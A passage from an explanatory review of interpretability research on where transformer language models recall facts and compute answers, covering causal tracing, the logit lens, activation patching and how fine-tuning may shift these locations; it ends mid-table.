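# Where language models retrieve answers, and how fine-tuning moves that location: evidence from causal tracing and the logit lens

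## How a language model's layers produce an answer, and what "location" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Most are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen similar layers. Each layer revises numerical vectors and passes them to the next layer. When such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", some part of the stack supplies the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of trained networks, have been trying to find out which part, and whether the location changes when a developer trains the model further.

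Much of the evidence comes from two methods. Causal tracing damages the input, restores one internal vector at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The logit lens decodes the vectors after each layer into words, as if the model had stopped there. Each method yields a layer number, but causal tracing identifies where restoring a vector most helps recover the answer, while the logit lens identifies where the answer becomes readable.

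### One prompt through the layers

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model works on. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits this prompt into five tokens, one per word. Rarer names can take several tokens each. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. From then on, the model keeps one vector per token, called the hidden state, and every layer updates all of these vectors. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google chat model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) examine in *MicroLens*, has 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each.

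Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_t^{0}$ for the embedding. If one leaves out the normalization steps that rescale vectors along the way, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a standard layer computes

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

$$a_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\ldots,h_t^{\ell-1}), \qquad m_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(h_t^{\ell-1}+a_t^{\ell})$$

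Here $a_t^{\ell}$ is the output of attention and $m_t^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. For token $t$, each head scores every token $s$ by how well a "key" vector computed from $s$ matches a "query" vector computed from $t$. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds the weighted mix of the tokens' transformed states to the state at $t$. A mask restricts $s$ to $t$ and earlier positions, so the state at "France" can include information from "capital" but not from "is", and only the state at "is" can include information from the whole prompt.

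The MLP processes each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $x$ is the token's incoming state, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

Since every step is an addition, the state at any layer is the embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far:

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{k}+m_t^{k}\right)$$

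Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The logit lens simply applies the model's final output step to the sum at a middle layer, which is possible because the sum has the same number of dimensions at every layer.

That output step takes the state of the last token, $T$, after the last layer, $L$. In the form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, it is a normalization, a matrix multiplication and a softmax:

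$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_T^{L}), \qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

LN is the normalization. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each word in the vocabulary, and multiplying by it gives each word $w$ a score, or logit, $z_w$. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities $p(w)$, where the sum is over all words $v$. A word whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

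There are two accounts of which layers turn France into Paris. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, ran 225 prompts about capitals through GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. Attention heads in layers 9 and 10 carried the country's name to the last token. The name became noticeable there at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10, with late MLPs pushing the state toward the answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarize the other account from earlier work. In that account, early attention gathers a name onto its last token, early MLPs load facts about the entity onto that token, and later attention moves the requested fact to the end of the prompt. So the step from France to Paris happens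 in late layers at "is" in the first account and in early layers at "France" in the second, though both routes can exist in one model.

### Four senses of "where the answer is"

An imaginary model with 12 layers, numbered from 1, illustrates the distinctions. Only three layers matter here. The MLP in layer 5 holds the association between France and Paris. At the token "France", it adds a vector that identifies Paris, but in a direction that doesn't affect the score the unembedding matrix gives any token. Attention in layer 9 copies that vector to the token "is". The MLP in layer 11 then converts it into the direction that the unembedding matrix scores as "Paris".

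| Sense of location | How to test it | At "France" | At "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that store the answer | Change the weights | MLP of layer 5 | None |
| States from which a probe can recover it | Train a small classifier on the states | From layer 5 | From layer 9 |
| States that the model's own output step decodes as the answer | Apply the final normalization and unembedding | Never | From layer 11 |
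| States whose replacement changes the answer | Swap in the state from "The capital of Italy is" | Layers 0 to 8 | Layers 9 to 12 |

Layers 5, 8, 9 and 11 are all defensible answers to where "Paris" is in the model, even though the example involves only one fact and one mechanism.

The natural way to test whether a layer stores a fact is to edit the layer and see whether the fact changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by altering one MLP matrix. The edits achieved on average more than 96% of the maximum possible gain at every layer tested except the last. The layer where causal tracing had located a fact explained almost none of the variation in success. Overwriting a fact at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored it. This makes sense because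 the layers add to a running sum, so a later addition can outweigh an earlier one.

Storage also seems to be spread out. Hochman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has to process the subject of a fact in several layers before the answer is available, and that for 80% of facts a second set of layers would also work. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the component also varies, with GPT-based models concentrating facts in early MLPs and Qwen-based models in attention.

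Probes, by contrast, can recover information that the model doesn't use. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover information from hidden states. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) stresses that it measures whether the information is decodable, not whether the model relies on it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) contains an extreme case. In Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, intervening on the states had its largest effect at layer 5, but a probe reached perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, so its score could not have singled out that layer. When the information is a fact, a probe trained on the pair France–Paris can also return "Paris" from the embedding of "France" alone, before any of the model's layers have processed it.

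The last two senses correspond to different layers in Gemma-3-4B-it. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model a few examples of countries with their capitals and then asked about Russia. When they replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan at layer 21 or below, the answer became Tokyo. When they made the swap at layer 22 or above, the model still answered Moscow, because the information about the country had already moved to later tokens. The handoff layer for this prompt is therefore layer 22, the first at which the swap has no effect. On a separate set of one-fact questions, where the logit lens could read the correct answer before the model wrote any reasoning, the answer first became readable at a median of layer 25. The prompts differ, so the exact gap means little, but the handoff comes before the answer is readable, as in the imaginary model.

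Even replacement experiments can give different layers for factual recall, depending on what they measure. Hochman and colleagues froze the subject's state at a given layer, copied it into all the layers above, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. The average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. This is the point at which the subject's state needs no further processing, whereas the handoff is the point at which no later computation needs that state. A study that reports the first point will place factual recall early, and one that reports the second may place it past the middle of the stack, without the two results conflicting.

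A successful swap also does not prove that the state contained the answer. Replacing the embedding of "France" with that of "Italy" at layer 0 changes the answer from Paris to Rome, just as typing "Italy" in the prompt would. The swapped state carries the country's identity along with any facts the model has attached to it, so this test alone cannot show which of the two accounts of how the model gets from France to Paris is correct.

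Still, there is a rough common order in which useful features form first and the decoded answer tends to appear last. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and found that the decoded prediction made very little progress through the early-to-middle layers. Earlier probing and patching studies had found that useful features form in those layers.

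### Answers that a model looks up and answers that it works out

A factual answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, is one the model must look up because nothing in the prompt implies it. A procedural answer, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the word "paris" in capital letters, follows from the prompt by a rule. The first sense of location means something different for a procedural answer, because no weight stores the 21 and the weights hold, at most, a method for computing it.

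Language models appear to draw on training data differently for factual and mathematical questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two Cohere models' responses to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (55% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter model, 30% for the 35-billion one). For the mathematical questions, it almost never did. A document that helped with one calculation of a slope tended to help with the others, as one would expect if the models had learned a method.

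It is less clear whether the two kinds also use different machinery. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports, from a test set of only 60 questions, that disabling the components most active in recall reduced factual accuracy but left reasoning intact, and that disabling the reasoning components did the reverse. But Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that recalling a capital, uppercasing a word and putting a verb in the past tense all rely partly on the same mechanism, a simple vector that an MLP adds to the state, so some rule-following may work much like a lookup.

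A comparison between facts and procedures also has to hold the token position fixed, or an effect of position can be mistaken for a difference between kinds of answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a model that learned a board game through reinforcement learning. Swapping in the answer-position state from a board with a different best move at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose that move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the swap. The same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This doesn't establish that worked-out answers form late, because in the imaginary model above, swapping the state at "is" also has no effect before layer 9, even though the answer is a plain fact.

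### What further training changes

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into a descendant. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. Developers supply prompts with example responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from target text. A reward function scores these responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward function might be a program that checks a sum or a second model that predicts human preferences.

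Either method can train all the model's weights or only a small set of added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W + BA$. $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension, called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA also lets an experimenter choose which layers to train. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) restricted training to the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The model learned new facts best when they trained the late layers and poorly when they trained the early ones. New procedures generalized best to unseen cases when they trained the middle layers. The result for facts is somewhat at odds with ROME, which edits layer 6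 of 28 in GPT-J by default, and is another reason to doubt that a fact is stored in one place. However, the experiment tests where a model can learn when only some layers are trainable, while ordinary fine-tuning can update all of them.

Chat models are harder to compare with their base models because developers wrap each message in a chat template, special markers that show who is speaking and where the reply should begin. The last input token, from which the model predicts its first word, is then usually part of the template rather than a word like "is". In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) trace questions about countries and continents and measure at this final position. If a base model gets the bare sentence and the chat model fine-tuned from it gets a wrapped question, the two runs differ in input as well as weights, and a change of input alone can shift the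 location. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

Fine-tuning could move some of the four locations and not others. Suppose that fine-tuning the imaginary model delayed only its translation step, from layer 11 to layer 12. The logit lens would show Paris one layer later, but the stored fact, the probe's results and the handoff would stay where they were. If fine-tuning instead delayed the copying step from layer 9 to layer 10, the handoff would come later, but the logit lens would still show Paris at layer 11.

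## Causal tracing of factual recall

To show that fine-tuning has delayed a step in recalling a fact, we need to know when that step happens in the original model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing to find this out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means swapping in a hidden state from another run. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

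### Three runs of the same prompt

Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The trace needs three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the hidden state of every token after every layer.
2. In the damaged run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The other words stay intact, so the prompt still calls for a city but no longer identifies which one.
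3. In the restored run, the subject has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the saved clean one. Everything after that point runs without further interference.

A full trace repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer, which gives a grid of results. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten different noise samples for each prompt.

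The measurements are differences between probabilities of the correct answer. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{damaged}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE}(t,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}}(t,\ell) - P_{\text{damaged}}$$

TE is the total effect of the damage, and IE is the indirect effect of the one restored state. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the damaged run, and restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 15 raises it to 0.35. The total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring this one state recovers a little over half of the probability that the noise removed.

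Indirect effects can overlap, so they are not shares of the total effect. Restoring the state at "downtown" after layer 35 might bring the probability to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.40. Added to the indirect effect at "Needle", this would make 0.70, more than the total effect of 0.60. The two overlap because the state at "Needle" influences the answer through the state at "downtown". Restoring the last token's state after the last layer always recovers the full 0.60, because the output step uses only that state.

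When the subject has several tokens, the timing of information flow alone would produce a peak somewhere in the middle layers, whether or not those layers store the fact. Restoring one token's embedding leaves the others noisy, so the effect at the last subject token can grow over the early layers as attention gathers the rest of the name there. The effect then shrinks near the handoff layer, because later tokens have already taken their information from damaged states. When the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding undoes all the damage, so the effect is complete at layer 0, before the model has recalled anything.

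### The two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records they built to test edits to a model's knowledge. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the damaged ones, and the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

Two places on the grid stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, where the design of the test guarantees a large effect. The other, a new finding, was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15 (of layers 0 to 47), almost half of the total effect. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at this token separately for each fact, the probability rose to 19.5% on average, about 11 points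 above the damaged run, so the best layer evidently differs from fact to fact.

To find out which part of a layer matters, they restored the outputs of the MLPs or of attention instead of whole hidden states. Restoring the output of a single layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 points, in a window around layer 17, while restoring attention outputs raised it by at most 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring its outputs in the best window, around layer 32, raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%.

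Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a hidden state at the subject depends on the MLPs. They restored the state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their damaged values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. A clean state from a low layer therefore seems to help only if the middle MLPs can process it, and that processing seems to be finished by the higher layers. From this they proposed that each middle MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds properties that the model has memorized about it, and that attention in high layers copies the accumulated result to the last token. They also edited MLP weights in this range of layers, but a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

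*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* argues that the test with fixed MLPs doesn't suppress the influence of attention enough. It instead blocked each module's output outright and found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention in the early layers at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues had seen a hint of this in GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers), where attention in the first layers at the subject was more prominent than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might hold some of the facts, or that a shallower model has to gather the name within a layer or two. Restoring attention outputs cannot rule out the second possibility, which would not involve storage.

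Some individual facts differ from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame", which looks more like an educated guess than recall of where she died.

### Blocking the route from subject to answer

Causal tracing finds states that can restore the answer, but it doesn't show when information passes from one token to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured this directly by blocking attention. They set the attention score between the last token and a chosen earlier token to minus infinity before the scores were turned into weights. This made the weight zero, so the last token could take nothing from that position in that layer. Because information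 could still pass through a neighboring layer, they blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the last token before the information about Beats Music does. Geva and colleagues combined this result with several other experiments to produce a three-step account of factual recall.

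The model first adds information related to the subject to the state of the subject's last token. Researchers measured this by decoding that state into words at each layer and counting how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the state at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL yielded words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related words climbed through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's embeddings. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

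In the next step, relation propagation, the states of the non-subject words seem to need little preparation. When Geva and colleagues gave the upper attention layers early versions of the subject's states, the rate of answer extraction fell by as much as half. Early versions of the non-subject words' states reduced it less.

In the last step, attention at the final token uses the relation to extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject representation. Geva and colleagues decoded what attention added at the final token in each layer of GPT-2 XL. For 68.2% of prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention rate fell to 30.2%.

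They argue that attention does more than copy the answer. When attention extracted an answer from the subject's state, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words decoded from the state, and attention brought it to the top. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head also mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, which suggests that attention stores some facts itself. The low rank is limited evidence, because a state can carry the answer in a direction that the output step doesn't score, like layer 5 of the imaginary model. But the head weights are separate, strong evidence against the claim that the middle MLPs supply the whole fact.

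Fine-tuning could affect any of the three steps. It could delay the enrichment at the subject or the extraction at the last token, but only a delay in extraction would necessarily make information move between the two positions later.

### Recall, repetition and guesswork

The layer at which the decisive state moves from the damaged token to the last token also depends on the kind of completion. Completing "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia" takes familiarity with the phrase more than knowledge about a subject. In traces of GPT-2 XL on about 40 hand-picked prompts, the state moved at around layers 10 to 15 for strings such as ".co.uk", around layers 15 to 22 for stock phrases in plain English, and near layer 30 for facts such as the capital of Wales. The sample is small, and the noise was about five times as strong as in the original experiments. The factual prompts were also harder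 for the model and tended to have more words between the damaged token and the end, although a few checks suggested that the distance made little difference. Still, the gap of some 15 layers between verbatim strings and facts is too large to be explained by a small error in reading the plots.

A model can answer a factual question correctly without recalling the fact. It can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorized her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate test sets for the different cases and ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

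| Type of completion | How Saynova and colleagues selected it | Where MLPs mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct, stable across paraphrases, about a well-known subject, with no giveaway in the name or wording | Middle layers |
| Heuristic | Stable across paraphrases, but about an invented person, with a giveaway in the name or wording | Late layers, last token |
| Guess | The right type of answer, such as a city, but unstable across paraphrases | Late layers, last token |
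| Ordinary text | A Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or number | Middle layers |

An answer counted as stable if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question. Saynova and colleagues used the subject's Wikipedia page views as a rough proxy for whether a model had memorized a fact. The invented people don't require this proxy, since no model can have memorized facts about them.

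The results support the middle-layer site for genuine recall, but they also show that earlier averages mixed different processes. Among the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, Saynova and colleagues judged that the model probably uses heuristics to answer 510 and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for it to have memorized. The two groups may overlap, so between 42% and 72% of the set is doubtful evidence about recall. This seriously complicates comparing a base model with its fine-tuned descendant. If fine-tuning made a model rely on heuristics more often, its average trace would shift toward the late layers even if the recall of memorized facts had not moved.

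The row for ordinary text poses a different problem. If middle MLPs at the subject also matter when the next word states no fact, their importance in a trace isn't enough to show that the model is recalling a fact. They may have a more general role, such as identifying the subject. The two processes aren't identical, though, since Saynova and colleagues found differences between ordinary text and exact recall when they blocked attention.

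### Noise, windows and backup routes

Adding noise is an odd way to remove information, because it produces embeddings that never occur in training. The main alternative is to swap the subject for another real one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

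Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise breaks mechanisms that have little to do with the missing information. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". One attention head in the first layer normally detects that "John" appears twice. When they added noise to the second "John", this head largely lost its normal attention pattern and appeared to harm the answer, although earlier work had shown that it helps. This didn't happen when they replaced the name with another one instead of adding noise.

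Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping over adding noise, but they don't call the results from noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J swapping gave the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and when they also corrupted the token after the subject. The amount of noise matters more than its distribution. With noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect became too small to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cautions that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the correct completion.

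Swapping, however, reveals only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In an example from the same guide, Angela Merkel is replaced with Joe Biden. Components that represent "political leader" receive the same information in both runs, so tracing does not reveal them. Noise removes that shared information too, so some of the extra height of the noise peak may reflect a real contribution from middle MLPs that establish what kind of thing the subject is. That would also fit the result for ordinary text.

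The choice of measure matters as well. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus that of the swapped prompt's answer, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". They rescale it so that the damaged run counts as 0 and the clean run as 1:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{damaged}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{damaged}}}$$

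If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the damaged run and 1 in the restored run, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5. Because the logit difference has no lower limit, this measure can reveal components that work against the answer. Such components are easy to overlook when measuring probability. If the damage has already lowered the probability of "Paris" to 0.05, restoring one of them can lower it by at most another 0.05.

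Restoring several layers at once makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of MLP layers gives a more pronounced peak than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. Restoring one MLP's output leaves the MLPs above it computing from a mostly damaged state, but restoring a window makes every MLP output in it clean, regardless of its input. Meng and colleagues used windows because single layers had so little effect, which they took as a sign that information accumulates over many layers. That is a reasonable interpretation, but their MLP peak at layer 17 reflects the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22. It cannot show that layer 17 has a special role, or that any one layer has lost its role when the peak moves.

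Backup routes make it harder to infer which layers a model depends on. Suppose two groups of layers can each supply "Seattle" independently. Blocking one changes little because the other compensates, so a blocking experiment makes both look unimportant. Restoring either one brings the answer back, so a restoring experiment makes both look decisive. The results reverse if the model needs both groups together, because blocking either one removes the answer and restoring only one does nothing. Hochman and colleagues found that a second set of layers would also work for 80% of facts, which suggests that backup routes are common. A high indirect effect is therefore evidence that a state is enough to recover the answer, not that the model depends on it. The best protection against this mistake is to use both kinds of experiment, and for GPT-2 XL both indicate that information about the subject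 moves to the last token through attention in the middle-to-upper layers.

A causal trace may not even reflect anything the model has learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, in which a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions because it hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. A causal trace also makes hundreds of comparisons per prompt, but chance is unlikely to explain the two sites in GPT-2 XL, since Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts and the 95% confidence intervals separate the peaks from the surrounding layers.

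Confidence intervals don't rule out that the architecture produces part of the causal tracing pattern. A random network would also show full recovery at the last token of the last layer and from the embedding of a single-token subject. Meloux and colleagues propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For causal tracing, one could trace a randomly initialized copy of GPT-2 XL, treating its top-ranked word as the "answer", and measure how much of the middle-layer peak remains. Saynova and colleagues' traces of ordinary text serve as a milder control, and the peak did not disappear in them.

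### Several paths through individual neurons

Work from 2026 has followed facts below the level of layers, to individual MLP neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming state and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that small sets of neurons carry steps such as getting from a city to its state, and that steering these neurons changes the answer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This wasn't a test of factual recall, but it suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small minority of neurons at each step.

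Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied factual recall in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They translated neurons' output vectors into words and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the model seems to recall it through several paths that a researcher can interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. Such a neuron supplies a word that several facts share, and other neurons have to provide the rest of each fact.

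This helps explain why Meng and colleagues saw so little effect from any single MLP layer and needed windows of ten layers. It also bears on their conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds in general, fine-tuning could shift part of a recall by a few layers, and causal tracing could detect the shift, even though the model still adds much the same information to the residual stream.

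## Causal interventions on answers that must be worked out

Adding noise to the name "Space Needle" can prevent a model from identifying the subject of a prompt, but a question such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" has no single subject, because the answer depends on two numbers and an operation. Researchers who study such questions usually patch between two intact prompts that differ in one ingredient, such as a number, a rule or an instruction. They copy a state from the run on one prompt, the donor, into the run on the other.

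### Swapping the numbers in a sum

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied this design mainly to GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Suppose the donor prompt is "How much is 11 plus 7?" and the receiving prompt is "How much is 5 plus 20?". They copied the output of one MLP or one attention layer, at one token, from the first run into the second. Then they measured how far the prediction moved from 25 toward 18. If $r$ is the donor's result, $r'$ is the receiving prompt's result, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the swap, the indirect effect is

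$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

If the swap raises the probability of "18" from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers that of "25" from 0.60 to 0.40, the two terms are 4 and 0.5, and the indirect effect is 2.25. These are relative changes, so a low starting probability can inflate them. Stolfo and colleagues found the same important sites when they measured differences in log probability, which low starting probabilities inflate much less.

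The swaps had large effects in three places. One was the first layer's MLP at the two numbers, which is unsurprising because those are the tokens that differ. The other two were at the last token, in the attention of layers 11 to 18 and in the MLPs around layer 20.

To separate the components that carry the numbers from those that carry the result, they used pairs of sums with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers should still affect the prediction, while one that carries only the result should not. The effects of attention followed much the same pattern across layers, but the late MLPs lost most of their influence. Raw effects shrink anyway when the answers match, because the two terms of the formula then have opposite signs, so a better comparison is the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that comes from the last token in the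 second half of the model.

| Task given to GPT-J | Share from late MLPs at the last token |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different results | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same result | 4.4% |
| Finding a number stated in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 write the result. The peak was in the same place for all four operations, whereas the main site for facts was in early layers at the subject. Arithmetic and factual questions shared 9–10% of the 400 most influential neurons in layer 19, no more than chance, while sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50%.

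Part of the contrast with factual recall comes from the prompts. A model can load facts about the Space Needle as soon as it has read the name, but the state at "11" cannot contain the sum because it has no access to the "7". But GPT-J doesn't finish the sum at the "7" either, even though it has all the information by then. Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B showed the same pattern. A similar site appeared in Pythia after fine-tuning on three-number problems, which raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%.

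The inputs to a question can have different handoff layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces a Llama model on sums with weekdays, months and hours, such as finding the day four days after Monday. The number reaches the last token at layer 15. The starting day reaches it at about layer 18, and the result appears there at about the same layer. These layers come from patching, and logit lens results can differ from patching results on arithmetic.

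### Separating a condition from its answer

Changing a number changes every later step of the calculation as well as the answer, so a successful swap doesn't reveal which step the state had reached. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, solved this problem for simple rules. Their standard prompt gave the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples. When this receiving prompt contains the number 8, for example, the model answers "dog". They paired it with donor prompts that varied the truth of the condition separately from the answer word.

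| Donor prompt | Is the number above 5? | Donor's answer | Output if the state carries the condition | Output if the state carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number 3 | No | cat | cat | cat |
| "Dog" and "cat" exchanged, number 8 | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| "Dog" and "cat" exchanged, number 3 | No | dog | cat | dog |

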